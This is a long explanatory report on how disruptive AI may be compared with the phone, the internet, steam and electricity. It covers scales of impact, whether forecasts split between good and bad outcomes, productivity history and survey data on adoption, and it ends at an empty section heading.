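# How disruptive AI could be, and whether its outcomes divide between prosperity and hardship

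## What the claim means and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of computational techniques for making machines behave intelligently, for example by recognising images, translating text or writing computer programs. Two claims about its future are common. The first is that advanced AI will change the world more than the internet, the mobile phone or any earlier invention. The second is that such a disruptive technology will probably lead to either a golden age or widespread hardship. People often make both claims together. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has called AI "more profound than fire or electricity" and spoken in the same passage of its tremendous positive sides and its real negative consequences. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) open *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* with his remark and then ask what it could mean.

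The claim conflates three questions: how large AI's impact will be, whether it will be good or bad, and how likely each outcome is, from worst to best. Answering one does very little to answer the others. Electricity and nuclear weapons both had an enormous impact, but few people would rate them equally good. Two people can also agree that AI will be mildly good on average while one expects that result and the other expects either a triumph or a disaster.

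### Words for the size of an impact

Economists call a technology a general-purpose technology if it spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving long after its introduction, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example, since it made the light bulb and the telephone possible. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, lists the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet, and argues that AI belongs with them. That may well be right, but it would only show that AI is the same kind of technology as the internet, not that it is a bigger one, as is popularly claimed.

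The term "transformative AI" sets a higher bar. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* points out that this definition is based on AI's effect on the world rather than a comparison with the human mind. A system quite unlike a person could therefore qualify. No laboratory test can show that a system is transformative, because the evidence has to come from its effects on society.

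Other writers use the word more loosely, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three grades. All three require "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources it has. The grades differ in breadth (how many parts of life change) and extremity (how much they change).

- Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
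- Transformative AI, in their sense, would change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A general rise in productivity would be a sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI would also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical grade, and this report uses the term in his sense from here on. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology has ever caused change of that grade. They attribute such change to clusters of technologies, together with other social factors. They argue that this does not rule out AI, because AI is less a single invention than a method that produces a cluster of them, such as language processing, computer vision and robotics.

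Some researchers define transformative AI by a numerical threshold. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, sets it at AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a widely cited report on when transformative AI might arrive, sets it at growth in the world economy of 20% to 30% a year. Statisticians could check either threshold, which is an advantage, but one could be met without the other. AI might take over half of today's tasks while the remaining tasks kept growth below 20%. Neither threshold depends on whether people end up better off.

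### The Technological Richter Scale

The Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*, is the most convenient way to compare AI with particular inventions. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents about ten times the impact of the level below, and inventions at each level are correspondingly rarer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Silver's description at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, surveyed 339 experts using a shortened version with slightly different examples.

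| Level | Technology of the ... | Silver's examples | Examples in the survey by Murphy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | year | Post-it notes (low 6), video recorder (high 6) | video recorder |
| 7 | decade | credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) | credit cards, social media |
| 8 | century | automobiles, electricity, the internet | electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | millennium | fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons | agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
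| 10 | epoch | AI taking over humanity's dominant position | the rise of humans |

Silver puts the internet at level 8. The mobile phone appears in neither set of examples, but Mowshowitz thinks level 7 is reasonable for it and level 8 is plausible.

Given these placings, the first claim contains two claims of very different strength. AI needs to reach only the upper part of level 8 to outdo the internet and the mobile phone, but it would have to pass agriculture and fire to outdo every earlier invention. That means reaching the top of level 9 or level 10, which on a logarithmic scale is a further factor of ten or more. Silver separates the two claims in ChinaTalk's interview *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*. He gave a 50% chance that AI will be more important than the internet or the automobile without fundamentally reshaping human dynamics, which would still satisfy the weaker claim.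 He gave a 25% chance of something far more dramatic on a short timeline, and a 25% chance of the same thing one to three decades out.

The scale is useful, but forecasts on it are best read as careful opinions about rough size. Nobody has said what quantity grows tenfold from one level to the next, and people rate the same technology differently. Silver rates the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, somewhere in the 7s; Mowshowitz polled his readers and moved it down to a low 6 at best. The disagreement over nuclear weapons is more serious. Silver places them at level 9, above electricity, because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity and he is counting expected effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place them in their lowest grade, below electricity, because they changed few parts of life. Both placings are defensible, yet they rank two well-understood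 technologies in opposite orders. Murphy and colleagues told their panel that they would never score the question against reality because it is "inherently subjective".

### What two peaks would look like

The second claim is about the shape of a probability distribution. Suppose we score how well things turn out, with 0 for a world about as good as today's, negative numbers for hardship and positive numbers for prosperity. Someone thinks a bad kind of future and a good kind are equally likely. Outcomes follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on −2 for the bad kind and +4 for the good kind, and both curves have the same standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter. This person's overall probability distribution is the average of the two curves.

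If the standard deviation is 1, the distribution is bimodal, with two clear peaks. About 34% of the probability lies between −3 and −1, another 34% between 3 and 5, and only 2% between 0 and 2, a band of the same width. People seem to have this shape in mind when they predict a golden age or hardship with little in between. If the standard deviation is 4, the two bell curves merge into one hump that peaks at +1, so middling outcomes are the most likely even though the person still believes in two kinds of future. The band from 0 to 2 now holds 15% of the probability, more than the 13% between −3 and −1.

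An equal mix of two normal curves with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. This is because a normal curve is shaped like a dome within one standard deviation of its mean and like the side of a bowl further out. If the point halfway between the means is more than one standard deviation from each, both curves are bowl-shaped there and their sum has a dip. If it is closer, both are domed and their sum has a peak there. In the example, the halfway point is 3 units from each mean, so the peaks merge once the standard deviation reaches 3.

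For the popular claim to hold, the distribution must also have a deep dip between its two peaks. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the mix still has two peaks, but the lowest point between them is only about 9% lower than the peaks, which is too shallow a dip to describe as "little between".

### How a distribution can mislead

A range of outcomes can be wide without being split in two. Our World in Data calls the range of possible outcomes from AI "extraordinarily wide" and contrasts a flourishing future with the destruction of such a future. One can accept this and still expect an outcome in the middle. In the example above, the curve with a single peak is wider, with an overall standard deviation of 5, compared with about 3.2 for the curve with two peaks.

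Researchers who survey many forecasters often average their probability distributions into one pooled distribution. This can mislead in a subtler way, because the pool mixes each person's own uncertainty with the disagreement between people. Murphy and colleagues pooled their expert panel's forecasts by asking each expert for a middle estimate and for values the expert thought 25% and 75% likely to exceed the true outcome, fitting a smooth curve to each set of answers, and averaging the curves. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of such a pool is the average variance within individuals plus the variance of the individuals' means around the common mean. Across their questions, uncertainty within forecasters accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between them for 51%.

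Suppose that half of a panel is confident that outcomes will fall close to −2 and the other half is confident that they will fall close to +4, each with a standard deviation of 1. Pooling their forecasts gives exactly the two-peaked curve of the example, even though each member sees only one likely outcome. Nine tenths of the variance comes from disagreement between the two halves. A panel in which every member thought both outcomes equally likely would produce the same curve, so a reader needs the individual distributions to tell the two panels apart. Pooling can also hide a split that everyone expects, because averaging may smooth away the peaks if members put them in different places.

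The 49-to-51 division does not settle the matter for AI, because shares of variance do not determine how many peaks a distribution has. Murphy and colleagues also fitted only beta and gamma curves. A gamma curve never has more than one peak, and a beta curve can rise at both ends of its range but cannot have two peaks inside it. If an expert's view had two interior peaks, the fitted curve would not have shown them. The absence of individual two-peaked curves in the study is therefore weak evidence against the second claim, although this limitation is not a fault in a study of quantities such as the share of working hours that AI assists.

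Whether a distribution shows one peak or two also depends on the axis. If a survey question divides the single-humped curve with standard deviation 4 into seven boxes ("−4 or worse", five boxes of width 2, and "6 or better"), the boxes receive roughly 17%, 12%, 14%, 15%, 14%, 12% and 17%. The two end boxes are the fullest only because each covers everything beyond its edge. A change of units can have the same effect. Suppose someone's uncertainty about the chance of disaster forms a single bell when plotted in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not), centred on even odds with a standard deviation of 3. When the same uncertainty is plotted in ordinary percentages, 23% of it lies below a one-in-ten chance and 23% above nine in ten, while only 5% lies between 45% and 55%. Anyone who claims two peaks therefore has to name the axis,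 and there is no agreed unit for how well the world is going.

A scale that measures only the size of AI's impact can also hide a split between good and bad outcomes. The Technological Richter Scale counts a level-10 paradise and a level-10 catastrophe as the same result, so a forecaster torn between them would show a single peak at 10. Silver therefore draws a separate chart of good and bad outcomes at each level. Mowshowitz reports that, at level 10, the chart divides the odds evenly between very good and very bad outcomes. He agrees that outcomes would divide this way but thinks the odds of a good one are worse than even. The split applies only if AI reaches level 10. If the chance of that were one in ten, an even split would give each extreme a probability of 5%, and the other 90% would lie elsewhere, possibly in a single hump. The second claim therefore depends on the strong version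 of the first, because it requires a large chance of an extreme impact as well as a split between good and bad outcomes if that impact occurs.

### Where AI stands, and what evidence there is

AI in late 2026 can do substantial pieces of skilled work on its own. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the evaluation group METR found in May that a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The best model on METR's chart in April reached that rate on tasks that take an hour and a half. These results measure capability on one kind of work and don't show how much AI affects society.

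Evidence on how large that impact will be comes from the record of earlier technologies, measurements of AI in use, economists' models of growth, experts' forecasts (some of them on Silver's scale), and interest rates and asset prices. There are also philosophical arguments about how the possible outcomes are distributed, including the Dichotomy, the thesis that the long-run value of the future will be either near zero or very high whatever we do. In surveys, experts and the public estimate how likely good and bad outcomes are, and scenario studies describe specific ways each could come about.

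## How AI compares with earlier technologies

The Technological Richter Scale ranks the internet above the mobile phone but doesn't quantify the impact of either. Economists have measured some of the effects of both, and of steam and electricity before them, which provides a rough benchmark for AI. The measured effects of the phone and the internet are smaller than their fame suggests.

### Mobile phones

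The best-known measurement comes from *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007), which studied sardine markets in Kerala, a state in southern India, as phone coverage spread along the coast. Without phones, fishermen at sea could not find out prices on shore. They could usually reach only one market a day and had no way to store their catch, so they almost always sold at their home market. On one morning in January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their fish, while twenty-seven buyers at two markets within fifteen kilometres were about to leave with nothing. Jensen estimates that a boat landing at Badagara that day missed out on as much as 3,400 rupees in profit, or about $94.

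By 2001, more than 60% of boats used phones to arrange sales, and prices in different markets had moved much closer together. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 60–70% to 15% or less. Waste, which had averaged 5–8% of the daily catch, disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by 8% on average, while the price consumers paid fell by 4%. Jensen notes that a household's saving on sardines was extremely small compared with its total spending.

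The Oxford Internet Institute questions how representative these findings are, and other researchers dispute Jensen's method. Jensen's own discussion suggests one limit, which is that knowing the price elsewhere does not help a fisherman who has borrowed from a buyer and must sell to him. Fishermen in Kerala reported no such ties, but those in other places might.

In Kenya, people also came to use mobile phones for banking. M-PESA, which began in 2007, lets people store money on a phone and send it by text message, and local agents take deposits and pay out cash. In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, Suri and Jack (2016) compared the living conditions in 2014 of households that had gained many agents within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010 with those of households that had gained few. They estimate that M-PESA lifted 194,000 households, 2% of the Kenyan total, out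 of extreme poverty and led 185,000 women to move into business or retail. The comparison is valid only if agents did not favour places that were about to prosper anyway, and Suri and Jack's checks on earlier data support that. However, 35% of the households outside Nairobi had dropped out of the survey by 2014, and when Suri and Jack looked at growth in consumption instead of its level, they found a gain only for households headed by women.

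Neither study measures the total effect of phones, but the effects they could isolate were gains of a few per cent, in places where phones filled large gaps in communication and banking. AI could plausibly match those gains without being extraordinary.

### Computers and the internet

The evidence for computers and the internet comes from national productivity statistics. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists usually prefer TFP to measure technology's contribution because it excludes growth that comes just from buying more machines.

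In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The effect of computers appeared in those statistics about a decade later. According to Brookings, US productivity growth averaged 0.9% a year in the four years to the end of 1996 and 2.7% in the four years to the third quarter of 1999, although a statistical test put the underlying rise at only about one percentage point. *Growth in the "New Economy"*, which uses slightly different years, also gives a rise of about a point, from 1.5% to 2.6%. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, attributed about two thirds of the rise, or roughly 0.7 percentage points a year, to information technology.

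Even this may overstate the internet's contribution. *Growth in the "New Economy"* also tracks network capacity in use, which grew strongly throughout the decade but did not grow much faster in the second half, when productivity growth sped up. Falling computer prices fit the timing better. According to Federal Reserve research reported by Fortune (2026), TFP also lagged behind labour productivity during the boom, and the Fed's economists see the same gap in recent US figures.

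The boom was also short. US productivity growth fell back in the mid-2000s, and an extra percentage point a year for ten years raises output per hour by about 10%. Krugman found no great boom after the rise of the internet because he compared growth in labour productivity and TFP over successive 25-year periods, and a decade-long boom of one point adds only 0.4 points to a 25-year average. According to *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024), economists at Goldman Sachs expect generative AI to have a larger effect, adding about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, roughly the increase that followed the electric motor and the personal computer.

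Productivity statistics miss a good deal. A free search engine, for example, adds almost nothing to measured output, however much people value it. But the claim that AI will be bigger than the internet, if meant economically, implies roughly an extra percentage point or more of annual growth for well over a decade.

### Steam and electricity

Steam took far longer to show up in productivity figures. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts calculated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that steam added about 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870, about a century after Watt's patent.

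Electricity took about forty years to become widespread in American factories. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power at the turn of the century and reached half only around 1920. Productivity growth in US manufacturing surged in the decade that followed.

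A technology's peak yearly contribution to growth is a poor measure of how much it changes the world. At its peak, steam added less to growth each year than information technology did in the late 1990s, yet few people would say the internet changed the world more than the Industrial Revolution did. Steam contributed to growth for generations, and it came with railways, factories and cities whose effects are not counted as part of steam's contribution in growth accounting. AI could add more to yearly growth than the internet did in its best years and still change the world much less than the Industrial Revolution did. It could also start as slowly as steam and eventually have a larger effect than either.

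### Why the gains come late

New technologies are slow to raise national productivity partly because the industries that produce them start small. An industry's direct contribution to national productivity growth is roughly its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of the economy. If engine makers improve by 10% a year but account for 0.1% of GDP, they add only 0.01 percentage points. At 4% of GDP, the same improvement adds 0.4 points. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) note in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that steam-engine production reached 4% of British GDP only in the 1860s. Software production already accounts for about 4% of GDP in some economies, so they expect AI to avoid much of this delay.

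That is a good reason to expect a shorter lag, but it doesn't imply a larger effect. The 4% covers all software, much of it unrelated to AI. Bontadini and colleagues' central estimate is that AI will add up to one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. The American figure is about the size of the late-1990s rise.

The rest of the delay comes from reorganisation. A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shafts, and the ones that needed the most power stood closest to the engine. Factory owners who first bought electric motors often just replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of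 the work, in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This new layout required new buildings and managers who knew how to use them, and few owners would scrap a working factory to adopt it sooner.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe how reorganising work around a new technology distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce output worth 100. The firm buys a new technology and moves ten workers from production to redesigning processes and training colleagues. Measured output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10%, because statisticians do not count the better processes the ten are building as output. When the ten return to production, the new processes raise output to, say, 120. Measured productivity then rises by a third, which overstates the progress,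 because some of the output comes from an asset that the firm paid for earlier and the statistics left out. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a letter J. The paper estimates that counting the uncounted assets associated with computer hardware and software would put the level of US total factor productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

The J-curve explains why productivity figures can be weak at first even when a technology is important. But people can also use it to excuse a technology that will never pay off, since both kinds show the same early dip and nobody can tell them apart from the dip alone.

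Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, try to compare several technologies on the same timeline, counting from the first product of each that people could use. Both work at the AI company micro1, which has a stake in the subject.

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Spread afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and first power station, 1879–82 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | a tenth of factory power after 8 years |
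| Personal computer | microprocessor, 1971 | Apple II and its rivals, 1977 | 25% of employed adults used a computer at work after 7 years, 46% after 16 |
| Internet | – | commercial internet, 1995 | 16% used it at work after about 2 years, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI | AlexNet, an image-recognition system, 2012 | GPT-2, a text generator, 2019 | 45% used it at work after 7 years |

By this measure, AI has spread about as fast as the internet and much faster than the personal computer, but the result depends on the starting date. Few people had any use for GPT-2 in 2019. If ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, counts as the first usable product, AI reached the same share of workers in less than four years. Electricity would look even slower if the count started in 1882, when Pearl Street already had paying customers. Use at work is also an early stage of adoption. It shows that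 people have the tool, but it shows little about whether their employers have reorganized work around it.

### Engels' pause

In the early decades of Britain's industrialization, wages grew much more slowly than output. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845, when their country was the richest industrial economy in the world. Between 1840 and 1900, by Allen's figures, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

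Allen explains with one mechanism why wages first lagged and later began to catch up. New machinery made capital more productive, which raised demand for it. The profit rate roughly doubled between 1800 and 1840, and owners took most of the gains and reinvested much of what they earned. As factories and machines accumulated, capital became less scarce relative to workers, and wages began to rise faster.

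Other historians dispute parts of this. Much depends on the price index, since nobody in 1800 kept a full record of what working families bought. Charles Feinstein's estimates are about as pessimistic as Allen's, with the average working-class family's standard of living improving by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark used different prices and found larger gains for workers. Crafts raised a more basic objection in 2022, finding that labour's share of national income changed little even though workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker. He attributed this gap to the prices of what workers bought rising faster than the prices of what the economy produced, and argued that productivity growth was too modest to raise wages quickly in any case. If Crafts is right, Engels' pause is a precedent for a technological revolution doing little for most people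 for two generations, rather than for machines taking income away from workers.

The pause matters for the claim that AI will bring either a golden age or widespread hardship, because Britain had some of both in the same decades. For most workers the hardship came first, and a weaver who started work in 1780 did not live to see the later gains. Whether people experienced prosperity or hardship depended on who they were and when they lived.

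The computing era shows a milder version of this pattern. Esposito and Zhang compared US industries by how exposed their workers' occupations were to new automation patents. By 1982, relative to an average industry, one that was one standard deviation more exposed had lost jobs at established firms equal to about 5% of its 1978 employment and gained less than 1% at newer firms. By 1998, the best estimates were a loss of about 9% and a gain of about 6%, although neither differs reliably from zero. These estimates suggest that the losses came early and the replacement jobs came late, often at different companies, so the new jobs may not have gone to the people who lost the old ones.

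### The argument that AI differs in kind

The argument that AI will break with this record is usually about invention. People invented steam engines and power stations, and people still had to invent whatever came next. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He added the condition, which people often leave out, that the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

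A machine that surpasses us at everything, as Good defines it, also surpasses us at designing machines. The definition doesn't settle whether anyone can build such a machine or whether the process would keep going. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, in which case the gains would shrink and the explosion would end. Growth models make this condition precise. Good's argument also doesn't establish whether the result would be pleasant, beyond the proviso about control.

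Economists call something an invention in the method of invention if it makes research itself more productive. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the compound microscope as an example. An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth only while people are adopting it, but a method of invention can keep growth higher for much longer because it lowers the cost of every later discovery. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), by the same economists, finds "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention of this kind.

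Bontadini and colleagues also classify earlier technologies by whether they are general-purpose and whether they improve the process of inventing. Steam power and electricity were general-purpose but did not improve inventing. Hybrid corn did, because it gave breeders a method for producing better varieties for each region, but it was useful only in farming. Deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, does both, as does information and communications technology, so this combination is not unique to AI. Computers have helped scientists for decades, yet they had little visible effect on productivity statistics at first, a puzzle noted by Robert Solow, and the strong growth that followed lasted only a decade. Helping researchers is therefore evidently not enough to give AI a larger effect than the internet.

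A machine that replaces researchers would be new. Every earlier method of invention still needed people to use it, so the number of trained people limited how fast discoveries came. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, extends the point from research to work in general. When a machine took over one job, people moved to jobs that no machine could yet do, because people were more adaptable than any technology. The essay argues that AI may become the first technology more adaptable than people, and that at some point it could learn the new jobs faster than people can retrain for them.

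The essay is sceptical of dramatic change in the next few years, but it illustrates what could follow with a story about robots on the asteroid Ceres. Ten thousand robots land in 2055 and double their number every year, reaching about ten million after ten years. If they then double every six months, there are about ten trillion after another ten years. The arithmetic is right, but the story depends on robots being able to build every part of themselves on an asteroid without human help, which nobody has come close to showing.

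The story does answer the objection that regulations, bottlenecks and politics hold technology back. The essay accepts that they do, but only "for a while", because sufficiently independent machines could go where those obstacles are absent. A reader's comment below the essay raises better objections. The essay treats the long-run record of world output as accelerating growth, but the line has been roughly straight on a logarithmic scale since 1950, which means growth at a steady percentage rate. The reader also notes that when an AI system fails at a task, the user generally cannot train it to do better and has to wait for the next model. AI systems may therefore be becoming more capable without gaining the adaptability on which the argument relies.

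### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case on the other side. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will shape how AI spreads and can remain in control of it, as they did with electricity and the internet, and that its effects will unfold over decades. They count both of those earlier technologies as normal, so a normal technology can still have major effects.

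Narayanan and Kapoor separate steps that discussions of AI often run together. Researchers find a new method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations change how they work to benefit from them. They argue that rapid progress on the first step does not speed up the last by much. Where mistakes are costly, as in medicine, users have good reasons to wait for evidence that a system is safe, and regulators often require it. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that many American hospitals used and that performed badly when outside researchers checked it. Some knowledge also comes only from using a system in the real world, and more computing power does not shorten the time it takes to see whether a hospital's patients recover or relapse.

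Narayanan and Kapoor use electrification as a precedent, and their critics object most strongly to this comparison. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that AI is already spreading quickly, even in fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution, because individual doctors and lawyers can use a chatbot without waiting for their institution to adopt one. Electrification was also delayed because factories had to change their buildings to use electricity well. An AI system that could do everything a remote employee does would need far less reorganisation, because it could work with an office's existing email and documents.

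The two camps disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. In a joint article of November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. They also agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until systems can do nearly everything people can, and that such systems, if built and deployed soon, would not be a normal technology. They still disagree about how soon such systems could arrive and how much institutions would slow their effects.

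The argument that AI is a normal technology is persuasive for hospitals and courts. It is weaker for the companies that build AI, which need nobody's permission to use their systems in their own research. If AI breaks with the historical pattern, it will probably do so first at those companies. The argument also does not rule out hardship, because its precedents include electricity and the internet but also, in effect, the Industrial Revolution, when wages were poor for two generations.

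### What a handful of cases can show

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which most economists expected large advances in AI but still forecast economic growth near recent trends. Their reasons included adoption lags and the record of earlier general-purpose technologies.

If ten earlier technologies are comparable to AI and none of them ruined civilisation, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that AI will do so at 1 in 12, or about 8%. For an event that has not happened in n trials, the rule gives a chance of 1 in n + 2 on the next trial. The uncertainty is wide, because even if each technology had carried a 26% risk of ruin, there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance of all ten passing safely. Both calculations assume that AI is a random draw from the same set as technologies like the steam engine, which is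 disputed. They also ignore survivorship bias, since people could not have observed a record that included a technology causing human extinction.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that history contains no true singularity, meaning a break so sharp that existing institutions cannot cope, and that societies eventually absorbed even the largest shocks. Its examples include the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people. By that standard, society could absorb AI and people could still suffer severe hardship.

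Makrehchi argues that AI resembles different things in different respects. He compares it with nuclear weapons for its risk of irreversible disaster, with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and with fifty years of computing for the way it spreads. These comparisons lead to different forecasts. The one with computing suggests another decade or so of good growth, while the one with nuclear weapons highlights a small chance of disaster. The Second Thoughts essay compares AI with the rise of *Homo sapiens*, which is the only event at level 10 on Silver's scale and was bad for most other large animals.

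People comparing AI with earlier technologies can also take the size of its effect from one case and the speed from another. In *Closer to Language than Steam*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) argue that AI is less like the steam engine than like writing, because it extends thought instead of muscle. Writing had an enormous effect, but it spread over centuries, as Makrehchi notes. Fang and colleagues nonetheless suggest that AI's gains could come faster, citing how quickly ChatGPT gained users.

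Fang and colleagues also express the comparison mathematically. In their model, cognitive output depends on human capacity, accessible knowledge and effort, each raised to some power, with the powers adding up to one. Writing and printing multiply only knowledge, whereas AI multiplies both capacity and effort. If all three powers are one third, doubling knowledge raises output by 26%, while doubling capacity and effort raises it by 59%. AI has a larger effect for the same proportional boost only because the model assumes that it acts on two terms and that writing acts on one. The paper does not estimate any of the quantities from data, so the equations restate the analogy and cannot test it.

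It would be better to identify the feature that supposedly makes AI different and look for it directly. Makrehchi would count it as evidence of a break with the past if AI systems substantially improved their own training without human oversight, or if harms grew faster than the institutions meant to contain them. Both tests are sensible, although he sets no threshold for either. He also suggests that AI remains within the normal pattern as long as simple trends continue to predict its performance. This seems mistaken, because performance that doubled every few months would be predictable and could still transform the world.

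## What AI in use has changed so far

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has been widely available for about four years. That is long enough to measure how many people use it, whether it makes them more productive, and whether employers are hiring fewer workers.

### How many people use it

The most detailed US figures come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have surveyed about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter since August 2024. They ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then ask about use outside work. They modelled the wording on questions the US Census Bureau asked about computers between 1984 and 2003, which makes it easier to compare the two technologies.

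Respondents come from an online panel, so they are not a random sample. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues weight the answers to match official population statistics, and their results then agree closely with government surveys on matters such as tenure and working from home. People who join online panels may still be keener on new software than others are, which could make the survey overstate AI use. The survey probably also misses some use, because people don't always notice the AI inside other programs.

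Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026. Including private use, the figure for all adults under 65 was 62%. In the latest survey wave, from August 2026, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* puts use at work lower, at 40.5%, and overall use at 60.8%. Each wave includes roughly 3,500 workers, so chance alone would rarely move the figure for use at work by almost five points, but a change in who joined the panel could. One wave is too little to establish a decline.

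Other surveys of AI use at work have had mixed results. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* follows three such surveys. One of them, by Hartley and colleagues, also found a fall, while the polling company Gallup found a rise. Gallup found that 52% of workers were using AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

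Use is much less common among older people, whom Bick and colleagues leave out. Pew Research Center's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults ever use a chatbot, but only 23% of those aged 65 and over. Two thirds of the non-users, or about a third of US adults, think they are unlikely to start within a year.

### Whether AI has spread faster than the internet

People often cite the speed of adoption as evidence that AI will be bigger than the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) finds that overall use of generative AI has grown faster than use of the personal computer or the internet did, counting from the first mass-market version of each. A St. Louis Fed publication of the same title starts the count for the PC in August 1981, when IBM released its model, and for the internet in April 1995, when it opened to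 commercial traffic. The natural equivalent for generative AI is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Esposito and Zhang, of the AI company micro1, instead count from the Apple II and GPT-2, but they also use 1995 for the internet. The table applies both sets of dates to the same survey results on workplace use.

| Technology | Counted from | Share of workers using it | Years to reach that share |
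|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | Apple II, 1977 | 46% in 1993 | 16 |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 46% in 1993 | 12 |
| Internet | commercial opening, 1995 | 42% in 2001 | 6 |
| Generative AI | GPT-2, February 2019 | 45% in May 2026 | 7 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 45% in May 2026 | 3½ |

The choice of starting date affects only the comparison with the internet, and ChatGPT seems the fairer starting point. Researchers and students used email for years before the internet opened to commerce in 1995, so comparing that opening with GPT-2 would compare the public launch of one technology with an early version of the other.

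Even so, rapid adoption is weak evidence of a large impact, because a technology can be cheap to try without being very useful. AI spread quickly partly because people already had the computers and internet connections it needs. An IBM PC cost well over a thousand dollars in 1981, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free.

### How much people use it

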